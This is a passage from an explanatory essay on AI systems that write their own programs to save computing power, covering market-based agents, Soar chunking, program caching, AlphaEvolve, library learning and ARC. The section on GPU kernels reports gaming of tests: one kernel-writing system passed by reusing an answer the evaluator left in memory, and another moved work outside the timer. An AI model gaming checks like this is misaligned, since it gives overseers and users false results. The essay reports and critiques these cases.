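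Suppose the first agent pays 2 for control, the second pays the first 5, and the third pays the second 8 and then solves the problem for a reward of 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2. Only the third agent receives the reward directly, but the first two earn money by reaching positions from which another agent can make progress. Rich agents produce mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes agents that lose their starting capital. A small tax on computation discourages slow code.

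In the economy, everything has an owner, who can refuse to sell, and payments between agents neither create nor destroy money. Baum and Durdanovic tested what happens without these two basic rules. When they picked auction winners at random, with higher bids only improving the odds, Hayek never solved a Blocks World problem with more than six blocks. When agents could obtain money from nowhere, they evolved to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the problems.

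In this version of Blocks World, the task is to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. The only reward is for a complete copy. Rush Hour is a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a marked one.

| Task | Help from people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | A function that counts correctly placed blocks | Almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run |
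| Blocks World | No counting function | Problems of about 50 blocks |
| Blocks World | No counting function, but an instruction that picks one of two branches at random | Evolved the counting function itself, but solved only 20-block problems consistently after a week |
| Rubik's Cube | A function that counts correct squares | 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, 40% with 30 |
| Rush Hour | Instructions for finding the car in the way | 15 of 40 puzzles over all runs, at most nine in one run |

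Hayek needed about a week of learning on a 450 MHz PC to reach the 200-block result, after which it solved new problems in a few seconds. More than 1,000 agents had settled into three roles that nobody had specified. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones and "closers" declared the job done. A neural network with the same counting function solved problems with at most eight blocks, and genetic programming managed four or five.

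The results are impressive for a search that started from random code. But they don't test the claim that people can't write the program, because Blocks World is easy to program by hand. Baum and Durdanovic knew a recursive method that solves it at any size. A later version, Hayek4, used a more expressive language and did evolve a general solution. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes an independent reimplementation of Hayek4.

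On Rubik's Cube, the Hayek economy improved for a few days and then stopped, because the next useful piece of code was too long to find. Some versions of its language couldn't express the idea of a single small piece of the cube, so the experimenters had to add it. They also tried agents that specialised in creating other agents. These learned to do so 30 to 50 per cent better than a control, but used so much extra computing time that the system overall did no better.

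### Sokoban and the end of the project

Schaul's thesis tried the next step, combining Hayek with hand-coded concepts. Schaul wrote modules for tasks such as moving a barrel to a destination and opening a blocked area, then let the economy combine them. With a basic set of instructions, the system solved levels with one or two barrels. With the full set, it also solved the first of the 90 traditional levels, after an average of 165 auctions on that level, but none of the next four.

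Schaul counted a level as "understood" only if the system could solve it repeatedly with few wasted actions. The system did not meet this standard on the first traditional level. It met the standard on some two-barrel levels even though the agents were still making random choices. The most common successful program tried one hand-written module for bringing barrels home and, if that failed, another for opening up an area. Single all-purpose agents also tended to win, so the economy wasn't producing much cooperation. Schaul blamed this on the reward coming only at the end.

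This was an early test, since Schaul had less than six months for a project he expected to take at least three years. Most of the credit still belongs to the person who wrote the modules. A later solver built around human-designed features completed all 90 levels.

Baum named the larger system Artificial Genie, but there appear to be no published results from it. An undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes him as president of the Baum Research Institute, "developing technologies for AGI". He was still on the programme committee of the AGI conference in 2014 (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, eds., 2014). The Chess Programming Wiki's *Eric B. Baum*, also undated, describes him as developing algorithms to found a hedge fund. None of these sources explains what happened to Artificial Genie.

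### What current practice has in common with it

The economy has the clearest descendants. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places Hayek in a line that runs from John Holland's rule-based systems to later designs with different auctions. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) explicitly generalises Hayek to language models. Its agents all use the same model but have different prompts, and each has a condition for acting, a fixed bid and some wealth. Successful agents produce variations on their prompts, and amended prompts replace those of bankrupt agents.

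On a set of mathematics problems, an economy of agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent officially reported for the same model working alone without those restrictions. On a chip-design task, the economy slightly outperformed a single agent using the same model.

Other similarities don't require any influence from Baum. Programmers now often describe a function to a language model, supply tests and let the model write the code. If it fails, they break the task into smaller pieces, much as Baum's design tool would have had them do. AlphaZero's look-ahead search, with a trained network to evaluate positions, is close to a scaffold with one blank filled by learning. (Programmers also use "scaffold" for the code around a language model, which is a different meaning.)

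The main difference is where the detailed code comes from. Baum thought people couldn't write it, so he expected a search guided by examples to build it up from basic instructions. Language models instead learned to write code largely from programs that people had written.

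## When self-written programs save computing power

A system that reasons out a problem once and keeps the result as a program doesn't have to reason it out again. Baum's plan to cache the results of modules' work relied on this reuse, which is the main reason to think that self-written programs could save computing power as well as programmers' time. But the program will only work on some tasks, so the saving depends on how many it can handle and how much computing power it takes to find and run.

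### The break-even rule

Suppose a general solver, such as a language model, costs *g* per task. Finding a program costs *S*, and running it costs *r*. The program handles a fraction *f* of the tasks. It fails on the rest, but the system notices and hands them to the general solver. The average cost of a task is then

*r + (1 − f) × g*

because the system runs the program every time, and the general solver only after a failure. This is cheaper than *g* by *f × g − r*, so the program pays for itself after

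*S / (f × g − r)* tasks

In an invented example, the general solver costs 30 cents per task, while the program costs $500 to find and 0.03 cents per task to run. If the program handles 80 per cent of the tasks and the general solver handles the rest, the average task costs about 6 cents, and the program pays for itself after about 2,090 tasks. A company with 100 such tasks a day would recover the $500 in three weeks, but someone with ten a year would do better to keep using the general solver.

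If *f × g* is smaller than *r*, the program never saves money, however many tasks there are. This is unlikely here, because each attempt is so cheap that the program only has to handle more than one task in a thousand to avoid it. If each attempt cost 5 cents, the program would have to handle more than one in six.

The general solver may also get cheaper. If its price fell to 3 cents and the program still cost $500 to find, the break-even point would rise to about 21,100 tasks. But if a language model also searches for the program, *S* might fall to $50 too, and the break-even point would hardly move.

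The assumption that the system detects every failure is more worrying. Suppose 2 per cent of tasks get a wrong answer that nobody catches in time, and each mistake costs $15 to fix. That adds 30 cents to the average cost of a task, which is as much as the general solver costs per task, so the program loses money however often it runs.

### Soar and the cost of remembering

AI researchers tried this idea in the 1980s and found that retrieving a stored answer could be slower than working it out again. Soar, the cognitive architecture that Laird and Newell built with Paul Rosenbloom, stores its knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When its rules don't determine what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then traces which facts the answer depended on and writes a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the answer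 as its action. The next time the same facts hold, the chunk supplies the answer without a search.

Steven Minton ran into trouble with a similar system called PRODIGY, which learned rules to guide its own planning. A rule saves computing power only when it applies, but the system has to keep checking its conditions whether it applies or not. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), Minton defined the utility of a rule as

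*average saving when it applies × how often it applies − average cost of checking it*

The formula *f × g − r* also applies to a single rule, but the computing power used for checking adds up across rules. If checking one rule takes a thousandth of the computing power of a search, checking 1,000 rules takes as much as the search. A system can therefore learn many correct and occasionally useful rules and end up slower than before. Minton called this the utility problem.

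A single rule can also slow a program drastically, as Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990). Suppose Soar finds a six-step route across a grid and stores it as a chunk. The chunk's conditions are roughly that some square is next to the start, another is next to that one, and so on. To check them, Soar looks for every combination of squares that fits. With four neighbours per square, there are up to 4^6, or 4,096, partial routes. The original search may have tried only a handful, because other rules steered it towards promising squares. The chunk records the facts behind the answer but not the rules that guided the search.

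To address this, Minton had PRODIGY simplify the conditions of its new rules so that they took less computation to check. PRODIGY also estimated the utility of each rule and discarded those that used more computation than they saved.

Tambe and colleagues instead restricted how Soar could describe the world, so that each attribute of an object had only one value. A square would have one northern neighbour, one southern neighbour and so on, instead of four values for "next to". Each condition then matches in at most one way, and checking six conditions takes about six steps instead of thousands. But the chunks become less general. A route that goes north twice and then east needs a different chunk from one that goes east first, so Soar may have to learn many chunks where one would have been enough before.

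Better algorithms also helped. In a 1995 thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Robert Doorenbos described a way for Soar to skip most of the rules that can't currently apply, and tested it on systems that had learned more than 100,000 rules. This greatly reduced the utility problem when it came from the number of rules, though an individual chunk could still take a lot of computation.

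So the utility problem is compatible with the general claim about saving computing power. But it shows that *r* includes the computation needed to work out which stored program to use, and that this computation can grow as a system learns.

### Code that replaces a model's own calls

People now give language models a lot of recurring work, such as running the same analysis on new data. They can write the procedure as a "skill", a folder of instructions and files that the model opens when it needs them, but the model still works through the instructions every time. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work a model could turn into code. Their 87 tasks took a median of 14 calls to the model, many of them for mechanical steps such as copying a value from one program's output into the next command.

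The model first wrote the code in advance, from the instructions and the request alone. Running this code used about 29 per cent fewer tokens per task than following the instructions directly, but a single use took 24 per cent more once the tokens spent on writing the code were included. The model had to guess at details that only become clear once the job is under way. On 32 of the 84 tasks that finished in time, a program visibly failed and the model had to recover, which used up most of the saving. On ten others, the code gave a wrong answer without any error message.

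Their second method, SkillCache, has the model do the job once in the ordinary way and then works from a record of what happened:

1. A model merges the mechanical steps into programs. Anything that needs judgement stays as an instruction in plain language.
2. The system replays the programs in a fresh copy of the environment. If any fail, the model gets the error messages and can try again, up to three attempts in all.
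3. When the request comes up again, a small controller runs the programs one after another. It calls the model only for judgement, for missing information or when a program fails.

Repeating the same request then took 81 per cent fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74 per cent fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at a comparable success rate. The tokens saved matched those used for compiling after 1.1 and 1.5 reuses respectively. The baseline was the same model with the same hand-written instructions, which seems fair. The programs also remained effective when the researchers varied the requests in controlled ways, a harder test than repeating an identical request.

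These break-even points are far lower than those in the invented example because *S* is at most about one and a half times the computation of an ordinary run. The model has just solved the problem, so it only has to turn what it did into code, and the astronomical search bounds for blind program search don't apply. But the model can do this only for problems it can already solve, and it still has to do the original reasoning at least once.

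In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) try to remove the model from some tasks entirely, and they cite Soar's chunking as a forerunner. AUTO records what a model does and looks for a program, or a small trained classifier, that gives the same outputs. A guard compares each new input with the recorded ones. If the new input looks too unfamiliar, the model answers instead, and AUTO can use the new case the next time it compiles.

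On a stream of 300 support tickets, compiled code answered 253 and the total cost fell by a factor of 6.4, a saving of about a cent and a half. The baseline was largely an estimate, since Jaber and Jaber priced 218 of the tickets at the average cost of a recorded call instead of running the model on them again.

The guard was the weak point. It judged familiarity by wording, and with a loose setting, 48.9 per cent of the compiled answers were wrong with no warning. An avoided call saved about 0.006 cents, so a single misrouted ticket that costs one cent of somebody's time to fix cancels the savings from about 170 avoided calls. The quality of the guard therefore matters far more here than the price of the model.

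AUTO also gives some idea of how large *f* could be. Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1 per cent produced exactly the same output whenever the same input came up. Sorting tickets was completely repeatable, but only 17.5 per cent of the steps that wrote summaries were. Repeatability wasn't always enough. In one task the model always extracted the same details from a text, but AUTO couldn't build a program that produced them in the required format.

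*Agentic Compilation* (2026) uses two formulas to argue for compiling repeated jobs on websites. If an agent rereads the page at every step, its token use grows in proportion to the number of runs. A model that writes a script reads the page only once, however often the script runs. With ten steps and 5,000 tokens per page, for example, 1,000 runs would take 50 million tokens, against perhaps 5,000 to write the script. But the formulas have no term for failures, which is equivalent to setting *f* to 1. In practice, the model has to run again each time a change to the website breaks the script.

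Some abilities may not fit into readable code. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposed that language models write whole AI systems as plain code, mainly so that people could inspect them, but also in the hope that they would run faster. The prototype recognised a type of flower by combining small networks for petals, leaves and other parts. Together these networks had nearly 4,000 parameters and reached 76 per cent accuracy, while one ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters reached 92 per cent. This was an early prototype, and much better models now exist to write the code, but one would expect this approach to struggle with image recognition.

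### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

If a program runs often enough, even a slight improvement can save more computing power than a long search for it used. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to search for better programs. People wrote the outline of a program and left one function for the system to improve. The language model proposed new versions, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went back into the model's prompt as examples to build on. FunSearch produced new results in mathematics and better rules than the standard ones for packing items into bins. A typical search took about a million samples from the model.

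Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models, can rewrite entire files and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report several savings in Google's own operations:

| Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The rule Google already used | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average, cutting total training time by 1% |
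| Running an attention kernel on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |

The data-centre task resembles bin packing. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no other job can use. AlphaEvolve found a formula for assigning jobs to machines so that less capacity is wasted in this way. The formula is only a few lines long and takes almost no computing power to run.

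Google reported these savings without saying what the searches cost, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact break-even point, though it hardly matters at this scale. If a hypothetical company spent $10 billion a year on computing, saving 0.7 per cent would be worth $70 million a year, which would repay even a $10 million search in under two months.

The Gemini result shows how a large gain on one part can become a small gain overall. A kernel is a short program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. Making it 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about a twentieth of the total, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5 per cent.

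In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues kept training an open model on a single problem while it searched for a solution. The model wrote GPU kernels up to twice as fast as the best previous ones, and a run cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose a search costs $500, a GPU costs $2 an hour, and the new kernel halves the running time. The search pays for itself once the new kernel has done work that would have taken the old one 500 GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs that had been spending a twentieth of its time on the old kernel would recover the cost in about an hour.

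People still had to choose these problems and build the evaluators, and all of the tasks are easy for a computer to score.

### GPU code that only looked faster

Even running time is easy to measure badly. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing GPU kernels, and claimed that its kernels were typically 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. Outside users soon tested the code and found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original.

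The fault lay in the evaluator, which computed the right answer with the original code and left it in the GPU's memory. A new kernel could then pass by returning that answer without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, and began revising its tests and its claims. The system did this without being told to cheat, because it was searching for programs with high scores and the flaw let these kernels score high.

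The speed-up claimed in *CUDA-L1* (2025), by Li, Sun and colleagues, also shrank after publication. The first version reported an average of 17.7 times on a standard set of 250 kernel tasks, while a later version gives an average of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The team had also caught its system moving work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't cover. The revised result is still useful, but the median means that running time fell by less than about 30 per cent for half the kernels, and a few very large speed-ups pull up the average.

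Speed-ups also depend on how well the original code was optimised. A library's default settings are much easier to beat than code that experts have already tuned, so a modest gain over Google's production software may be a greater achievement than a tenfold gain over code nobody had tried to optimise. Human experts checked AlphaEvolve's final attention code instead of relying on the automatic tests.

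*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves, and found that systems with more reliable evaluators demonstrably improve more. The kernel results fit this pattern. In the break-even rule, a weak evaluator makes both *f* and the saving look larger than they are.

### Savings in building AI as a whole

A faster kernel saves computing power on one task, while better ways of designing and training models can reduce the computing power needed for almost everything a model does. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

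Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But it excludes the computing power used in the experiments behind the finished models, and it doesn't show whether people or machines found the better algorithms. Kaplan's evidence therefore supports the idea that good algorithms save a great deal of computing power, but it doesn't show that self-written ones do.

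Part of the measured saving may also depend on having more computing power, because some methods work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. On the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, however, the new methods might produce a model that the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times.

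The transformer is a real example of an algorithm that saves more computing power at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that its saving over the LSTM, an older type of network, is about sixfold for training runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which the transformer first appeared gives about 91-fold. Davidson thinks the resulting bias in measured progress is small if companies measure every few months, since their training runs don't grow much in that time.

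METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides more direct evidence about AI's part in the research. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

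Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR's researchers saw the evidence, and a doubling is a large effect.

It implies an even larger effect on researchers' work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest version of Cotra's model,

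*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)*

With a fixed amount of experiment compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the effective increase in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

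The square root is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. But if the model is roughly right, AI has mainly replaced human labour here, and experiment compute remains a limit. METR's finding is good evidence that AI can speed up the building of AI. It measures how fast models improve, though, so it can't tell us whether the process uses less computing power in total. The AI systems that assist the researchers need a great deal of it themselves. (The price of runs in which agents improve their own code is a separate matter.)

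METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is unfortunate because that analysis might have shown how much experiment compute matters.

### Saved or spent?

When a task gets cheaper, people often do more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. In the invented example at the start, the program cut the average cost of a task from 30 cents to about 6. If the company then runs five times as many tasks, it spends as much as before, and at ten times as many, its spending doubles.

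The rebound effect seems to be strong among AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supports more agent work, yet the industry has kept adding computing power. If Google's data centres also grew 2.6-fold a year, the 0.7 per cent of capacity saved by AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule would equal about three days of expansion.

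An obvious use for the extra capacity is more search, since attempts that need less compute make it practical to try problems that would previously have needed too much. Better algorithms can also make additional computing power more valuable. In Cotra's model, the more labour AI supplies, the more a company gains from each extra unit of experiment compute, so it has a stronger reason to buy more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Each unit of capability would then need less compute, but total compute use could still rise.

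## Whether machines find reusable modules of their own

A stored program saves computing power only if the system uses it again, so it matters which pieces of code go into the library. Baum wanted people to name the pieces, while Schmidhuber's OOPS kept its whole solutions. In library learning, a program synthesiser searches its own solutions for shared pieces and stores those as modules. If this works, designers don't have to choose between building a mind from modules and building it on one general mechanism, because the general mechanism could write the modules.

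### How DreamCoder builds a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe the best-known system of this kind. People give it a small programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks from one domain, such as editing text or drawing shapes. A few examples define each task. DreamCoder then repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which functions are likely to help, and the search tries the most probable programs first.
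2. It looks for pieces that the solutions share, and adds to the language those that most shorten the whole collection.
3. It trains the network on the solutions so far and on "dreams", which are practice problems it makes by running random programs written in the current language.

A small case shows how the extraction works. Suppose the language has no command for changing every item in a list, and the search has found one program that doubles each item and another that subtracts 1 from each:

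- *double(list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(2 × first(list), double(rest(list))))*
- *lower(list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(first(list) − 1, lower(rest(list))))*

Both return *nil*, the empty list, if there is nothing to change. Otherwise they change the first item and join it to the result for the rest. Only the change itself differs, so DreamCoder can replace it with a blank, *f*, and store the remainder:

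*map(f, list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(f(first(list)), map(f, rest(list))))*

The two solutions become *map(x → 2 × x, list)* and *map(x → x − 1, list)*. If every name, number and operator to the right of the equals sign counts as one symbol, each original solution has 12 symbols. The definition of *map* also has 12, and each new solution has 6. With two solutions the total is 24 either way, so the extraction only breaks even. With ten such solutions it falls from 120 to 72. DreamCoder minimises a similar total, although it measures size by probability instead of counting symbols:

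*size of the library + total size of the solutions rewritten with it*

A piece that only one solution uses makes the library longer without shortening anything else, so DreamCoder has no reason to store it.

Real solutions rarely match this neatly, because two programs can do the same thing in different ways. DreamCoder therefore considers many equivalent versions of each solution. In the example from which it extracted *map*, about 10^14 rewritings were possible, and it stored them within minutes in a structure of about a million nodes.

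### What DreamCoder learned, and the cost

DreamCoder can build new functions from ones it extracted earlier. Working on lists of numbers, it extracted a function for filtering a list, used it to write one for finding the largest item, and used that to write one for finding the *n*th largest. A sorting program then needed only five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

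The clearest measurements come from text editing, where a typical task is to learn from examples how to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 competition problems before learning and 79.6 per cent after, with ten minutes allowed for each. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Given the hour and eight processors per problem that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the competition's best entry. That entry had a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

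DreamCoder solved fewer new tasks without its library or without its neural guide, and also when it stored whole solutions instead of shared pieces. The library makes programs shorter but gives the search more functions to choose from at each step. The guide compensates for the extra choices by ruling most of them out.

DreamCoder usually trained for about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When Ellis and colleagues started it with little more than the basic commands of the 1959 version of LISP, it needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. By then it had reinvented *map* and most of the other standard tools for working with lists. Grand, Wong and colleagues (*LILO*, 2023) object that DreamCoder spends much of this time discovering things that programmers already know.

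So a machine can find useful modules for itself on a university laboratory's budget. But each library covered one narrow domain, and people chose the starting functions and a set of tasks with enough easy ones to start the process. A general intelligence would have to find its own sequence of tasks or learn without one.

### Adding a language model

Later researchers made both the extraction and the search faster. Stitch, the system in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), finds libraries of similar quality 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder does. Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a language model that proposes solutions from a description of each task. Their system, LILO, solved more tasks in all three domains they tested than a version of DreamCoder that also used language.

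LILO's extracted functions at first had names like "fn_42", and adding them to the prompt made the language model worse at solving tasks. Grand and colleagues then had a model write a name and a short description for each function, which helped. For example, the model gave the name "vowel_regex" to an extracted pattern that matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. A search without any information about English would have had to consider 26^5, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters to find that pattern. The language model had learned about vowels from human text, so the system was turning existing knowledge into reusable code more than it was discovering something new.

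Other systems had the language model build the library instead of using a separate extraction algorithm. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs in Isabelle, a language in which a computer checks every step. One part attempts the problems while another proves lemmas (small intermediate results) and adds them to a shared library. TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question it generates 15 candidate programs: five that don't use the library, five that add a new function to it and five that use a function already there. It then takes the most common answer. Both systems outscored simpler methods in their original tests, and their designers credited the libraries.

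### Libraries with almost no reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether these systems reused the lemmas in their libraries. They counted a lemma as reused if it appeared word for word in at least two successful proofs. Since a model might paraphrase a lemma, they also ran a more generous count based only on its name.

LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were in the prompt when the system solved a problem, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. By a more generous count, six did, and none appeared in three. TroVE finished with 15 functions for 3,201 questions. It reused two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, in a total of three correct answers.

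A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma would have to change for it to fit inside a proof. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved for a problem resembled parts of the resulting proof more than other lemmas by the same model did. But they were no more likely than the others to resemble parts of two different proofs, so the system was using its lemmas, but mostly only once each.

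In 2024 Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the gains came from correcting errors and from voting among several answers. Their later experiments suggested that the library systems had simply used more computing power. Judging by price, one LEGO-Prover attempt with GPT-4o took about six times as much computation as one attempt by the simpler method, and with o3-mini it took 14 times as much. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with TroVE in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. The simpler method's score rose from 12 to 24 per cent when it got 15 attempts per question, as TroVE had.

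| System and model | Library system against simpler method, as first compared | With equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover, GPT-4o | 29.3% against 23.1% | 23.8% against 23.1% |
| LEGO-Prover, o3-mini | 27.8% against 19.4% | 15.3% against 19.4% |
| TroVE, CodeLlama | 20% against 12% | 25% against 24% |

The last row also includes a correction to TroVE's voting code, which raised its score by three points. The remaining one-point lead wasn't statistically significant. More attempts give any method a better chance of success, as the 1/*p* rule predicts, so comparing methods with unequal numbers of attempts can make a useless library look valuable.

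The evidence against these two systems is strong, but it comes from small or old models tested on contest mathematics, and Ian Berlot-Attwell worked on all three papers. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that the questions may be too varied to share much beyond what standard software libraries already contain. This would explain the difference from DreamCoder, which starts with so few functions that almost any good extraction greatly shortens its programs. A language model starts with Python, whose programmers have been extracting useful pieces for decades. Reuse may be easier in other fields, such as proving software correct, for which *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries. There, a theorem about a piece of code can be useful again wherever that code appears.

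The model may also have modules that never appear in a library. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examines the internal activity of open coding models and finds separate components for what a program computes, which programming language it is in and which strategy it uses. Models trained on invented algorithms in Python could then write those algorithms in other languages. If this is typical, training already achieves much of what library learning is meant to do, but it produces modules that people can't easily read or edit.

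### Procedures in plain language

A more recent system gets better results by storing procedures as text. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the steps of its successful attempts into categories and write instructions for the most common ones. In murder mysteries, one recurring step was checking alibis. When the agent later uses one of these subroutines, the model carries out the instructions on the new case in a separate call.

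Average accuracy across five tasks rose from 38.8 to 67.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, and from 68.2 to 77.7 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same procedures as Python functions, accuracy fell in nine of ten comparisons. This makes sense for a task like weighing a suspect's motive, which is easy to describe but hard to code.

Given the LEGO-Prover results, the extra calls to the model may explain some of the gain, since with DeepSeek-V3 the method was on average the most expensive of those tested. But when Lei and colleagues kept the separate calls with Gemini and replaced the learned instructions with a generic one, accuracy fell by about 11 points, to slightly below that of the original agent, so the content of the library seems to matter here. However, the method can only learn from successes, and accuracy stayed near zero on a trip-planning task where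 the original agent produced two successful attempts.

These subroutines save people the work of writing procedures, but they save little computing power because the language model has to run every time the agent calls one.

### ARC as a test

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) makes it possible to compare these approaches on the same problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, as opposed to how skilled it already is. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three or four. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, with numbers for colours:

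```
1 0        1 0 0 1
2 1   →    2 1 1 2

3 3        3 3 3 3
0 4   →    0 4 4 0
```

The rule is to attach the grid's mirror image on the right. Real tasks use larger grids and rules such as "keep only the largest object" or "continue the symmetrical pattern". The tasks require basic knowledge of objects, counting and geometry, but no language or facts about the world. Nearly every task has a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help much.

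A system can attempt such a task by writing a program, such as *beside(grid, mirror(grid))*, and running it on the new grid, or it can predict the output directly. The advantage of a program is that the system can test it on the examples first and discard it if it fails. The computing power saved by reusing the program, as in the break-even rule, hardly matters here, because each task has only one or two test grids.

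### Hand-written pieces and learned ones

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, wrote grid transformations by hand and had a computer search for combinations that fitted the examples. The program scored about 20 per cent. In *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, a talk at MIT, Banburski and Alford (2021) thought this approach looked nothing like general intelligence. Alford argued that a large hand-written language wouldn't generalise, because the hidden tasks require different concepts from the public ones. Their group wanted to start from modules for the basic knowledge that ARC assumes, and have the system learn the rest.

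DreamCoder started with six functions and a selection of tasks about symmetry. It solved 16 tasks in the first round and extracted new functions from the solutions, including one that flips a grid from left to right. In the second round it solved three more. One of these required placing two copies of a grid side by side, but the language could only stack grids vertically, so DreamCoder flipped the grid along its diagonal, stacked two copies and flipped the result back. In the third round it used this method to solve tasks that mirror a grid in both directions. It stopped improving after that.

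These are real modules, and DreamCoder found them without help. But the experiment covered only a small, hand-picked part of ARC. Alford explained that progress stopped because the neural guide estimated which functions a program would contain, but not the order in which to apply them. Programs that needed many reflections, or eight separate colour changes, were still too long to find. Alford proposed running each partial program and consulting the guide again after every step. The search could also work backwards. For example, if the output is clearly one of the objects in the input, the search only has to work out which one.

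### Language models that write the program

Language models made it practical to search for programs in an ordinary programming language. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task. The system ran them on the task's examples and had the model revise the most promising ones. This solved half of the public evaluation tasks without a library designed for ARC.

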